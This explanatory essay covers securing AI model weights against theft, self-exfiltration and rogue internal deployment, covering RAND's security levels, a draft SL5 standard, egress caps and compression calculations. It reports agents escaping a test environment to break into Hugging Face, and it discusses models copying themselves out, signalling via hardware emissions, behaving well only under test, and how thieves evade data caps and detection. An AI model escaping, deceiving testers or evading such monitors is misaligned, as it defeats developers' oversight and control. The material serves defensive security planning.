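# Securing AI models against theft, escape and unauthorised internal use, and what the time gained does to the race to advanced AI

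## What is protected, and what delay can do

AI model security is the work of keeping an advanced AI model under the control of the company that built it, called the developer. The developer has to stop outsiders and its own staff from stealing the model, stop the model from copying itself to computers elsewhere, and stop anyone or anything from running it on the company's own machines without approval. Much of this is ordinary computer security, but it is unusual for most of the value to be in a single file, and for the model in that file to be one of the possible thieves. Protection mostly delays theft or escape and rarely makes either impossible, at least against a government's hackers or a very capable model. A good part of the subject therefore concerns how long the delay lasts, who gains time from it, and what they are likely to do with that time.

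### The file and the machines that hold it

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and they then hold what it has learned. The only other thing needed to run the model is its architecture, a comparatively short description of how the weights fit together. Anyone who has both can run the model on any large enough set of chips, and the developer may never find out.

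Developers keep weights on two main kinds of machine. A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips on which the developer produces the weights. The cluster and the systems around it also hold the training code, the data and half-finished versions of the next model. Researchers work there every day, more and more of them alongside AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). An inference server holds finished weights and uses them to produce answers for users. It is hard to defend because it has to both hold the weights and send data out. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, the traffic through a provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. A leading model takes up roughly one to several terabytes, so ordinary traffic adds up to the size of the model within days or weeks.

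A copied file of model weights is valuable because it contains the result of everything that went into making the model. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, described weights as the point where computing power, training data and improvements in method come together. Its figures are now dated, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to run one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. A thief pays only to run the model and avoids the training cost that anyone reproducing the weights honestly would have to pay. The thief also needs the architecture, which RAND thought a thief might work out from the structure of the weights.

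The cost of training a model understates what a thief gains by stealing its weights. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. The finished weights reflect what the company learned from that work, so a thief benefits from it without paying for the failed attempts. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and a data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front. These sums cover far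 more than a single model, but the cost of copying a model's weights does not rise with them.

A stolen copy has limits too, because it is a snapshot and comes without the developer's staff, chips or next model. Guarding a copy has no benefit if the developer has already published the model for anyone to download.

### Three dangers

People can steal a model's weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Nobody can recall the copies from strangers' disks. A thief must supply the chips, but can then run the model on machines that the developer cannot see or switch off, and can train it further to remove its safety training. Moving weights out of the developer's control, by any route and for any thief, is called exfiltration.

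In self-exfiltration, the model itself moves its weights. An agent with access to the server that holds its own weights might, for example, upload them to a rented machine and start a copy there. Nobody has reported a confirmed case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, wrote of models that "escape". The agents' commands did reach other companies' servers, but as ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out, the agents earned no money, bought no computing power and did not replicate, and OpenAI could still stop them by shutting down the runs. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly writes that AI systems have broken into and out of computer systems,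 but that full escape remains hypothetical, if perhaps near. Like a human thief, a model that did escape would have a copy on outside machines, and it would then have to keep those machines running.

A model can also escape human control without leaving the developer's computers. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI, defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It is a rogue internal deployment if the agents run on the developer's own computers. Suppose researchers let a model manage experiments on the training cluster, and inside a job they approved, it starts another copy of itself whose output no monitor reads. Alarms on outgoing data will not sound, because no weights have left the cluster. METR thought that agents inside the leading companies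 in early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment of this kind but could not make it hard to remove.

The term comes from Redwood Research's 2024 blog post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*. Redwood used it a little more broadly, for any copy of a model running without the developer's safety measures, and divided the cases by where the copy runs. In an external case, someone, or the model itself, has moved the weights to hardware the developer does not control. In an internal case, the copy runs in the developer's own data centre. People can cause internal cases too: an employee might ignore the rules, or hackers who cannot get the weights out might run the model there remotely.

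What the culprit gains depends on where the copy runs. A copy abroad is out of the developer's reach, but its holder starts with only the computing power they can find and has no access to the developer's later work. An unapproved copy in the developer's own data centre can use the developer's chips, which may be the best in the world, and the code and data from which the next model will be built. But the developer knows where it is running and can, at considerable expense, turn everything off.

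### The attacker's delay and the developer's

Security slows both attackers and developers, and discussions of "delay" often confuse the two effects. The attacker's delay is the extra time a thief or a misbehaving model needs to get the weights out or run them without approval. The developer's delay is the time its own researchers lose to locked rooms, approvals and restricted access. For the strongest protection of research know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to. They expect such measures to reshape how a company works.

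The value of delaying an attacker depends on how long the delay lasts. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts by speed. The fastest end before a person can react, as when 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights at the same moment. A leak that takes days or weeks gives a response team time to intervene. If it takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the attacker has all of it.

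The delay a defence provides can also shrink as attackers' tools improve. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to get into the accounts of some OpenAI users, including employees, in under three days. They were looking for flaws that OpenAI pays outsiders to find, and one of them estimated that he would have needed two to three months alone. This is only one man's estimate, and getting into user accounts is very different from getting access to model weights. But a defence rated at months of skilled human labour may hold for much less time when attackers use AI. This is one reason RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade protection by the strength of the attacker it can withstand rather than by a number of days.

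A small calculation shows how the two delays combine when the thief works for a rival developer. The numbers are invented. Left to itself, the rival would match the leader's new model nine months after the leader finishes it. With weak security, a thief copies the weights after one month, so the leader's lead (the time by which it is ahead) is one month. Strong security pushes the theft out beyond a year, but it also makes the leader finish two months late. The rival's own project keeps to its date, and the leader is therefore ahead by seven months. What remains after subtracting the leader's own slowdown is the net lead. In symbols:

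net lead = min(*t*, *L* − *s*)

Here *t* is the time from the completion of the weights to a successful theft, *L* is the lead the developer would have with no theft and no slowdown, and *s* is the slowdown. In the example, *t* rises from one month to more than twelve, *L* is nine and *s* is two, so strong security lengthens the lead from one month to seven. Once *t* is larger than *L* − *s*, further protection against theft adds nothing to the lead, because the rival will have built its own model before the thief succeeds. Any further slowdown then shortens the lead by the same amount.

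With a misbehaving model, *t* must instead be longer than the time people need to notice the attempt and stop it. The position of rivals matters only insofar as it tempts the developer to hurry.

### Two arguments for buying time

One argument for security concerns a model that training has left disposed to act against its developer. If such a model can copy itself out within an hour, the developer may never get another chance to correct it. If the copying takes months, a monitoring program, an auditor or an engineer may notice the attempt while it is under way. People can then cut off the model's access, look for what went wrong in training, and repair or withdraw the model before a complete copy exists elsewhere. Similar reasoning applies to a rogue internal deployment, but the developer has to slow it by limiting access to chips and code, because slowing the flow of data out of the building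 does not hinder it.

If delay fails to help, the most likely reason is that developers do not use the time they gain. OpenAI had time to act in 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 8 to 13 July, and OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but ITWeb reports that they continued operating inside OpenAI's own infrastructure until OpenAI's monitoring flagged them on 19 July. It is not obvious that more time would have helped OpenAI, since it had not acted on the warning signs it already had.

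Rinberg and colleagues observe that large, quick transfers are easier to detect than slow ones, and that any detection scheme leaves the attacker to choose between getting caught and leaking too slowly to be noticed. Leaking slowly gives the developer more days in which to find the theft, but less evidence on each day. To make use of the extra time, the developer needs a means of detection that does not depend on the volume of data leaving, and people with the authority to act on its alerts.

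The other argument concerns competitors. A rival who cannot steal the leader's weights has to build an equal model itself, which takes money, chips and time. The leader's lead grows. Developers who feel a rival close behind are under pressure to race, that is, to give up safety for speed; with the rival further back, the leader can afford to spend some months on testing and repair and still come first. (Whether it would spend them that way is another matter, and rivals might answer tighter security by racing harder.)

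A rival that cannot steal the weights will not necessarily fall further behind. In the formula above, protecting the weights raises *t* but does not change *L*, which can still shrink if, for example, a rival obtains algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, whereas know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that its spread could wipe out an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build. In October 2026, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder hidden behind the television in an executive conference room. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly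 affiliated with the Saudi government*, adds that prosecutors accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones. The allegations have not been proven in court, but if they are true, protecting the weights would not have prevented what he did.

A rival can also learn from a model without a break-in, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation. OpenAI has accused people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of running such a campaign from July 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports that, according to OpenAI, the operators manipulated its models into revealing reasoning that users are not supposed to see, but did not access any database or break any encryption.

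It is uncertain how far such borrowing closes the gap. If a leader uses nine tenths of its research computing to find out what works, a follower that learns the answer from the leader should be able to skip much of that work, and so should put a larger share of its own computing into final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in two Chinese companies. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, put about 23 per cent of its research computing into final runs, compared with about 10 per cent at OpenAI, which fits the pattern. Z.ai put in about 12 per cent, close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion because the comparison covered only three companies and the margins of error were wide.

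## Choosing how strong the protection must be

A developer has to decide whom to protect a model from before deciding how strongly to protect it. Measures that keep out hobbyists will hardly slow a foreign intelligence service, but a company with only hobbyists to fear would severely hamper its own work by adopting the stronger measures that might slow one. Most discussions of this choice use the five security levels that RAND proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

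### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 methods, or "attack vectors", that could help a thief reach a model's weights. Some are familiar from any office, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. Companies seldom plan for others, such as reading data from the electrical signals a machine gives off, placing a spy among the job applicants, or staging an armed break-in. Attackers had already used the great majority of the 38 methods in real attacks.

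RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, OC1 to OC5 (OC for operational capacity). The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 to 5. If a method scores above 1 for a class, the level meant to stop that class has to include a defence against that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company needs to defend against them only if it plans for attacks by governments. RAND adjusted the resulting lists of defences over several rounds with the experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

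| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks on anyone with a weak spot | Multifactor login; a log of who opens sensitive files; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; a programme to detect insider threats; two independent layers of defence |
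| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage with a hardware limit on output; chips that keep data encrypted outside a protected area; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network with no outside connection; nobody near the weights unsupervised; eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority a state gives to stealing the model. RAND's SL4 attackers can run more than a hundred routine operations a year. An SL5 attacker concentrates on one target, with roughly a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

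A security level describes a whole system, and the easiest way in determines it. If a company keeps its weights in storage that meets SL4 but leaves an older copy on a forgotten server, a thief will take the older copy. Spending more on software defences does not make up for a guard who takes bribes.

The upper half of the scale is much less certain than the lower half. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At the top, some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker. There is little public evidence to settle this, because, according to many of the national security experts RAND interviewed, the vast majority of the most ambitious state operations they knew of never became public. RAND presents its lists as a starting point for security teams, and not as a standard that a company could pass or fail. (They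 cover weights only. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since made a parallel five-level scale for algorithmic insights.)

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into something engineers can build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026. Security staff at several leading AI companies advised on it.

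The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls kept by NIST, the US government's standards institute. A control is a single requirement, and many controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording, fills in blanks and adds guidance. For example, one control calls for double interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from following an employee inside, but leaves their location open. Thiergart and colleagues require them at every entrance and exit of the zone that holds the protected systems. They adapt 43 controls this way, from ten of the catalogue's families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. A company that already follows the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 would add. But the 43 controls are only part of SL5, and later versions will build on a demanding US Defense Department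 baseline called Impact Level 6.

NIST is writing its own AI overlays, but for much less severe threats. In a draft outline on predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes that a system's failure would do moderate harm, and its overlays are optional.

The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough only if the slow parts already exist, which is why the draft begins with buildings, hardware and staff:

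- Chips need to protect a model even when the computer around them is in an attacker's hands. Manufacturers have to design this in before production starts. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for part of the job, and that commercial makers do not claim to resist physical attacks.
- Buildings follow the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have shielding against radio leakage, no windows except where safety codes demand them, and at least two authorised people present at all times.
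- Staff fall into five tiers according to their access, and the company checks the top tier again every 13 months. A private company cannot investigate people as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether its vetting could ever be good enough without government help.

The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and they are also unsure whether that is worth much compared with certification by a government.

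The SL5 network has no link to the outside world, so it is a poor fit for a company whose business depends on answering customers' questions online. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, for which the model is worth more when used internally than when offered to customers. In *Security*, a talk given a year earlier, Thiergart (2025) listed whether a company could keep serving users at SL5 at all as an open question. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built centres for running finished models at this level, but their operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

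### Setting a level and a date

RAND's scale relates security measures to attackers but does not prescribe which level to choose. To choose one, a developer has to decide which attacker to defend against, estimate when the model will be worth that attacker's best effort, and work out how long the protection takes to build.

RAND warns against deciding which attackers to expect by comparing the value of the model with the cost of stealing it. A newly found flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that keeps a stock of such flaws pays far less to use one again, so a model can be worth stealing even if its value is well below the market price of the flaws needed. The number of attackers also matters, because RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation. If one operation has a one in ten chance of success and ten groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds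 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

Thiergart and colleagues tie the date to the point when AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Anyone who steals such a model can use it to make better ones. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. Both companies have an interest in appearing close to this point, but security planners have to act before they know whether the forecasts are right.

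Thiergart argues that a rival who has nearly caught up still has reason to sabotage the leader, even if it has little reason to steal. If AI research is accelerating quickly, the leader could permanently lose its position after a few weeks of corrupted training runs, and two evenly matched rivals would have the most to gain from damaging each other. This argument depends on research accelerating as she expects. If progress stays gradual, a company that loses a few weeks can make them up. A developer who fears sabotage must protect data and code from tampering as well as keep the weights secret.

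Suppose a company expects to have a model worth a top-priority operation in January 2029. It needs six months to switch SL5 on, so chips, buildings and staff must be ready by July 2028. Say that suitable chips take two and a half years from the first talks with a manufacturer, buildings take two years and vetting takes eighteen months. (These three figures are invented.) The work can go on in parallel, so only the slowest part counts:

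latest start = *D* − *a* − *B*

where *D* is the date on which the model becomes worth the attack, *a* is the time needed to switch the protection on, and *B* is the longest building time. The company should have started in January 2026.

If the company starts in October 2026 instead, the chips arrive in April 2029 and SL5 is running in October 2029. For nine months it has a model that a state would make a top priority to steal, with only SL4 protection or less. It could finish the model and accept the risk of theft, or leave it unfinished until October and let a rival nine months behind catch up.

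If the model arrives a year early, the latest start is also a year earlier, in January 2025, before the Task Force existed. A company that is unsure of *D* therefore has good reason to order the slow items for the earliest date it takes seriously. If that date proves too early, it will have paid for shielded rooms before it needed them, but a company that starts too late cannot recover the lost time. RAND normally advises finishing one level before paying for the next, but it advises an organisation that has to move up several levels within a few years to begin the slowest parts of the higher levels straight away.

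### When the attacker already has a password

RAND drew up its scale with human thieves in mind. An AI agent that works on research inside the company starts with an employee's credentials and may have skills few employees have. In her talk, Thiergart called for companies to treat such models as a new type of insider. The draft standard lists misaligned models among the threats, but version 0.1 contains no measures specifically for them. Thiergart and colleagues say that the defences against states also address much of the threat from misaligned models.

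This is partly right. RAND's scale introduces insiders at SL3, and each class of attacker has all the abilities of the classes below it, so SL4 and SL5 already have to hold against a state with a helper inside the company. The scale therefore covers a skilled model with a password. But the assumption that a company can keep insiders few and watch each of them closely fits AI agents badly. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights. A company that uses AI agents for research may run far more copies than that, and it gives them access because the work requires it.

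Measures that limit what an account can do carry over well from people to AI models. Examples that work equally well against both are software that lets a user query the weights but not copy them, a rule that chips near the weights run only approved, signed code, and a hardware cap on outgoing data. Dual authorisation, in which two parties must approve a sensitive command, also carries over if at least one of them is human. If both are agents, two copies of the same model could approve each other's requests.

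Insider measures that depend on facts about a person work poorly for a model, which has no criminal record to check, does not travel, and has no career to lose by breaking a confidentiality agreement. The closest substitute for vetting is testing the model's behaviour, but a model might behave well only while it is being tested. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four insider measures in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Two of them, background checks and staff training, apply to people. Isolated test environments, meant to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, apply to the model. Checking training data for tampering applies to both, since an agent could corrupt its successor's training data as easily as an employee could.

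Cutting the network off from the outside world makes self-exfiltration much harder, but it does not prevent a rogue internal deployment, which needs no outside connection. Even for self-exfiltration, Thiergart and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an advanced model might send signals by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, and they give this as one reason for shielded racks. In the draft's main use case, protected models write and run their own research experiments within the sealed network. Thiergart and colleagues confine those experiments to environments with few privileges, away from the machines that hold the weights. Whether that is enough depends on how well the confinement works. Thiergart does not think any containment would hold a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) indefinitely, but she defends it as a way to gain time for better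 solutions.

A developer worried about its own model therefore learns only a little from its SL number. It has to check whether each measure would still work against someone who is already logged in.

### What the law and the companies' own rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against attack. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary but may become a minimum standard elsewhere.

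Under the code, each company that signs sets its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers the company intends to stop. The appropriate measures depend on this goal, as explained by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation. According to ASIS International, the goal must include insiders. SL3 is the first level on RAND's scale that covers insiders, so a company that takes this requirement seriously should end up near that level. The company also has to explain to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet the goal, and the code mentions RAND's report as one source of guidance. The weakness is that a company with a modest goal can meet it with modest protection.

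The largest American developers have also written policies that tie protection to what a model can do. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies often named the attackers to be stopped but had no concrete plans for security measures. The 2025 versions were more specific. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adopted RAND's security levels and recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which were aimed at non-state attackers and not at targeted operations by governments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger security for models it rated "High" in a dangerous ability, and stronger still for those it rated "Critical". None of the three policies committed its company to SL5.

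A company can rewrite such a policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security rules, and concluded that a working regime needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and penalties. The companies' policies set requirements, some clearer than others, but a company that writes its own rules and judges its own compliance faces no independent checks or outside penalties.

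### How well protected developers are

No leading developer has published an independent rating of its security on RAND's scale. The most specific outside estimate is from a May 2025 talk by Thiergart, who thought that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some companies were far lower. This was her own estimate, and she gave no measurements. She also leads an effort to persuade companies to do more about security, though her work with their security staff gives her a better view than most outsiders.

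Even this estimate may have been generous. Thiergart mentioned in the talk that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's list for SL2 rules that out, so any company where it happened had not fully met SL2.

The estimate is well over a year old, and the companies may have improved a good deal since. But RAND defines its levels by the attackers they stop, so a company that reached SL3 in 2025 and changed nothing afterwards could have dropped below it as criminals' tools improved.

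## Limiting how fast model weights can leave

Most secrets, such as a password or a set of design documents, fit into a single email, so whoever guards them has to stop every attempt to send them. Model weights take up terabytes, whereas a model's answers are mostly short pieces of text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a model with one terabyte of weights would have to serve 33 million people for a day to send out as much data as its weights contain.

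A developer can use this difference by setting an egress limit, a fixed cap on how much data may leave the place that holds the weights. For example, the only cable out of the building might carry at most 100 gigabytes a day. The cap applies equally to a foreign hacker, a bribed employee and the model itself, because it depends only on the volume of data. Unlike most other defences, it still works after an attacker has taken over every computer inside, as long as the attacker cannot alter the cap.

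### From a blog post to a working control

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked out the idea for language models in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), though he did not claim to have invented it. He hoped a cap on uploads could stop the weights from ever getting out, rather than only delaying them. This would be possible if a model's output over its whole working life took up less space than its weights.

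Greenblatt thought this possible because a company that expects a model to write far more text than it read in training would usually do better to put more of its computing power into training. A common rule for efficient training is that a model should read about 20 tokens for each parameter (each number in its weights). He concluded that a leading model's lifetime output was unlikely to exceed the size of its weights by more than a few powers of ten, and might be close to that size.

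Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. Eight billion books of 100,000 tokens each come to 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, which he called optimistic, the books would take up about 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. He gave a 25 per cent chance that a cap could cheaply force thieves to defeat the building's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that restricting uploads would be a useful defence even if it fell short of that. He was not a security expert, and no expert had reviewed the proposal.

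The hope that a cap on outgoing data could keep the weights in altogether has not held up well. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 blog post, puts OpenAI's output at roughly one terabyte of text a day and the weights of a leading model at roughly one terabyte. (The post's method should give about four terabytes a day, because a trillion tokens at two bytes each make two terabytes, not half a terabyte.) Even one terabyte a day adds up to 180 terabytes in six months, so a cap that still lets customers have their answers can only slow a thief down. Greenblatt's guess about the amount of text was in the right range, but models have turned out far smaller than he imagined.

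Anthropic adopted egress limits in May 2025 as one of more than 100 security controls in its ASL-3 protections. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the limits as preliminary. Anthropic's systems look for unusual amounts of outgoing data and can block the traffic. The company expects to eventually set the limits so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. The announcement does not give the cap, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. It reports that staff had to find out what data was leaving and why in order to set a limit, which also helped them detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic wrote that its first version of the ASL-3 measures would "almost certainly not be perfect".

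An attacker who can reconfigure the network equipment can raise a cap that exists only in software. Greenblatt therefore proposed cables that physically cannot carry more than a set amount, with several independent meters attached. Some of the meters would come from a separate manufacturing process, in case the usual hardware had a hidden flaw. A reader of Greenblatt's post added that a data cap can run on one simple processor, which makes it easier to trust. RAND's SL4 and SL5 both include a hardware limit of this kind. The connection can be slow, since a cap of 100 gigabytes a day works out to about nine megabits per second, less than many home internet connections provide.

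### How long a theft takes

The number of days a thief needs to get a complete copy of the weights out is

*T* = (*S* / *k*) / (*f* × *B*)

where *S* is the size of the weights, *k* is the factor by which the thief can shrink them before sending, *B* is the daily cap, and *f* is the share of the cap that the thief can use unnoticed. *T* covers only the transfer. The time it takes to break in comes on top.

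Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights take up 1 terabyte and the thief can shrink them tenfold, to 100 gigabytes. If the cap is 100 gigabytes a day and the thief can use 1 per cent of it, or 1 gigabyte a day, the theft takes 100 days. If the developer keeps the model at ten sites, each with its own cap of 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who has got into all of them can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 10 days. To avoid this, the developer has to set a single cap for all the sites together or keep the model at fewer sites.

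The 100-day figure also assumes that the thief wants to stay hidden. A thief who does not mind setting off alarms can use the whole cap (*f* = 100 per cent) and finish in one day, so the developer needs people who can cut the connection within hours, including at night and on public holidays. The cap must be low enough that, at full use, *T* is longer than the response to an obvious alarm takes. If a patient thief keeps *f* small, *T* must be longer than either the time it takes to find a hidden leak or the time the model stays worth stealing.

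Brown and colleagues give a simple way to judge whether *T* is long enough. If the developer has a probability *p* of discovering the theft each day, the thief finishes undiscovered with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 per cent, a thief who needs 100 days succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and one who needs 10 days succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. So the cap does little unless the developer has some way to discover the theft. The calculation treats *p* as fixed, but a thief who sends more each day probably runs a greater risk of discovery.

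### Making the answers smaller

The cap *B* has to leave room for the traffic customers need, plus a margin for busy hours, so the developer can lower it only by sending less data. Greenblatt pointed out that users already have their prompts, which are often longer than the answers, so the prompts don't need to be sent back. Hidden reasoning and discarded drafts can usually stay inside too.

The text that does have to leave compresses very well. In Greenblatt's scheme, the strong model runs in an inner data centre behind the cap, and an outer data centre serves customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The inner data centre uses the weaker model to predict each token of a finished answer from the ones before it. It needs to send only a fraction of a bit for a well-predicted token, and more for a surprising one. The outer data centre makes the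 same predictions with its own copy and uses the bits it receives to restore the exact text.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to compress answers from a large public collection of chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their original size. They then trained small add-ons to Mistral for ten topics, such as computer code and creative writing, which reduced the average to 9 per cent. When a program had to choose the add-on from the user's question alone, as it would in a real service, the figure was 10 per cent. If a company sends out one terabyte of text a day, compression to 10 per cent allows a daily cap of about 0.1 terabytes, as in the example above.

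A developer willing to change the wording can save more. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues had Opus, Anthropic's large model, solve competition mathematics problems and then restate each solution as briefly as possible. The short versions were about a quarter as long, and after compression took up 3 to 4 per cent of the original size. Picking the most compressible of several versions hardly affected how many answers were correct. But the experiment did not measure whether the short versions were clear and complete, which matters to anyone who wants an explanation as well as a result.

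Their most extreme method sends ten bits per answer. Haiku, a small model outside the cap, drafts a solution and asks Opus, which is inside, ten yes-or-no questions about it. Haiku then revises its draft using the replies. Ten bits are 0.06 to 0.4 per cent of a full answer from Opus. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku alone could not, Haiku solved 23 to 72 per cent on easier problem sets and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones after receiving the replies.

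These results exaggerate how much Opus passed on. When Haiku answered its own questions, it solved 19 per cent of the school mathematics problems it had previously got wrong, compared with 23 per cent when Opus answered. On a set of competition problems, Haiku did better without Opus, with 11 per cent against 7. Opus could also see the correct solutions while it answered, which it could not do in real use. The method might help a developer who wants to put its most capable model behind a very tight cap, but no service could depend on it yet.

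*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* uses these figures to calculate how long a theft would take in the worst case, in which the thief uses the whole cap and does not shrink the weights. With one terabyte of weights and one terabyte of text a day, the theft would take 1 day without compressing the text and about 10 days with the best compression that preserves the exact text. Rewriting would raise this to about 20 days. The ten-question method would raise it to 250 days if it worked every time. At the corrected traffic estimate of four terabytes a day, these times would be a quarter as long.

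The gains apply in full only against a thief who uses all of the cable's capacity. A thief who hides data inside ordinary answers is limited by the number of words that leave, which compression that preserves the exact text does not reduce. Suppose that half a per cent of a terabyte of daily text can carry hidden data. That is 5 gigabytes a day with or without compression, but its share of the daily cap rises from 0.5 to 5 per cent when the cap falls from a terabyte to 100 gigabytes. In the formula, *B* falls tenfold and *f* rises tenfold, so *T* is unchanged. Rewriting does slow this thief, because shorter answers have fewer words to hide data in.

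### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Engineers routinely compress weights by a factor of two to four to make a model cheaper to run. They rarely go much further, because the compressed model has to perform well and run fast straight away. A thief can compress the weights more, accept the extra damage to the model, and repair some of it with further training after the theft.

Brown and colleagues found that this makes a large difference to *k*. They report sixteenfold compression for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though going from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, falling from 70.5 to 65.5 per cent at about fivefold compression and to 48.5 per cent at about tenfold, though it had only a twentieth as much repair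 training.

They also suggest that larger models might shrink by a factor of 100 or more, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They estimated that a 160-fold reduction may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters. However, they only measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not test what the model could still do.

*T* is inversely proportional to *k*. In the illustrative case, raising *k* from 10 to 16 shortens the theft from 100 days to about 63, and raising it to 100 shortens the theft to 10 days. A developer who calculates *T* from the size of the file on its disks may therefore overestimate it by a factor of ten or more. The error is smaller if the developer already stores the weights at 8 or 4 bits per parameter, because those weights are already partly compressed. Developers can do little to reduce *k*. Brown and colleagues trained a model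 to be harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 per cent.

### How much a thief can hide in ordinary answers

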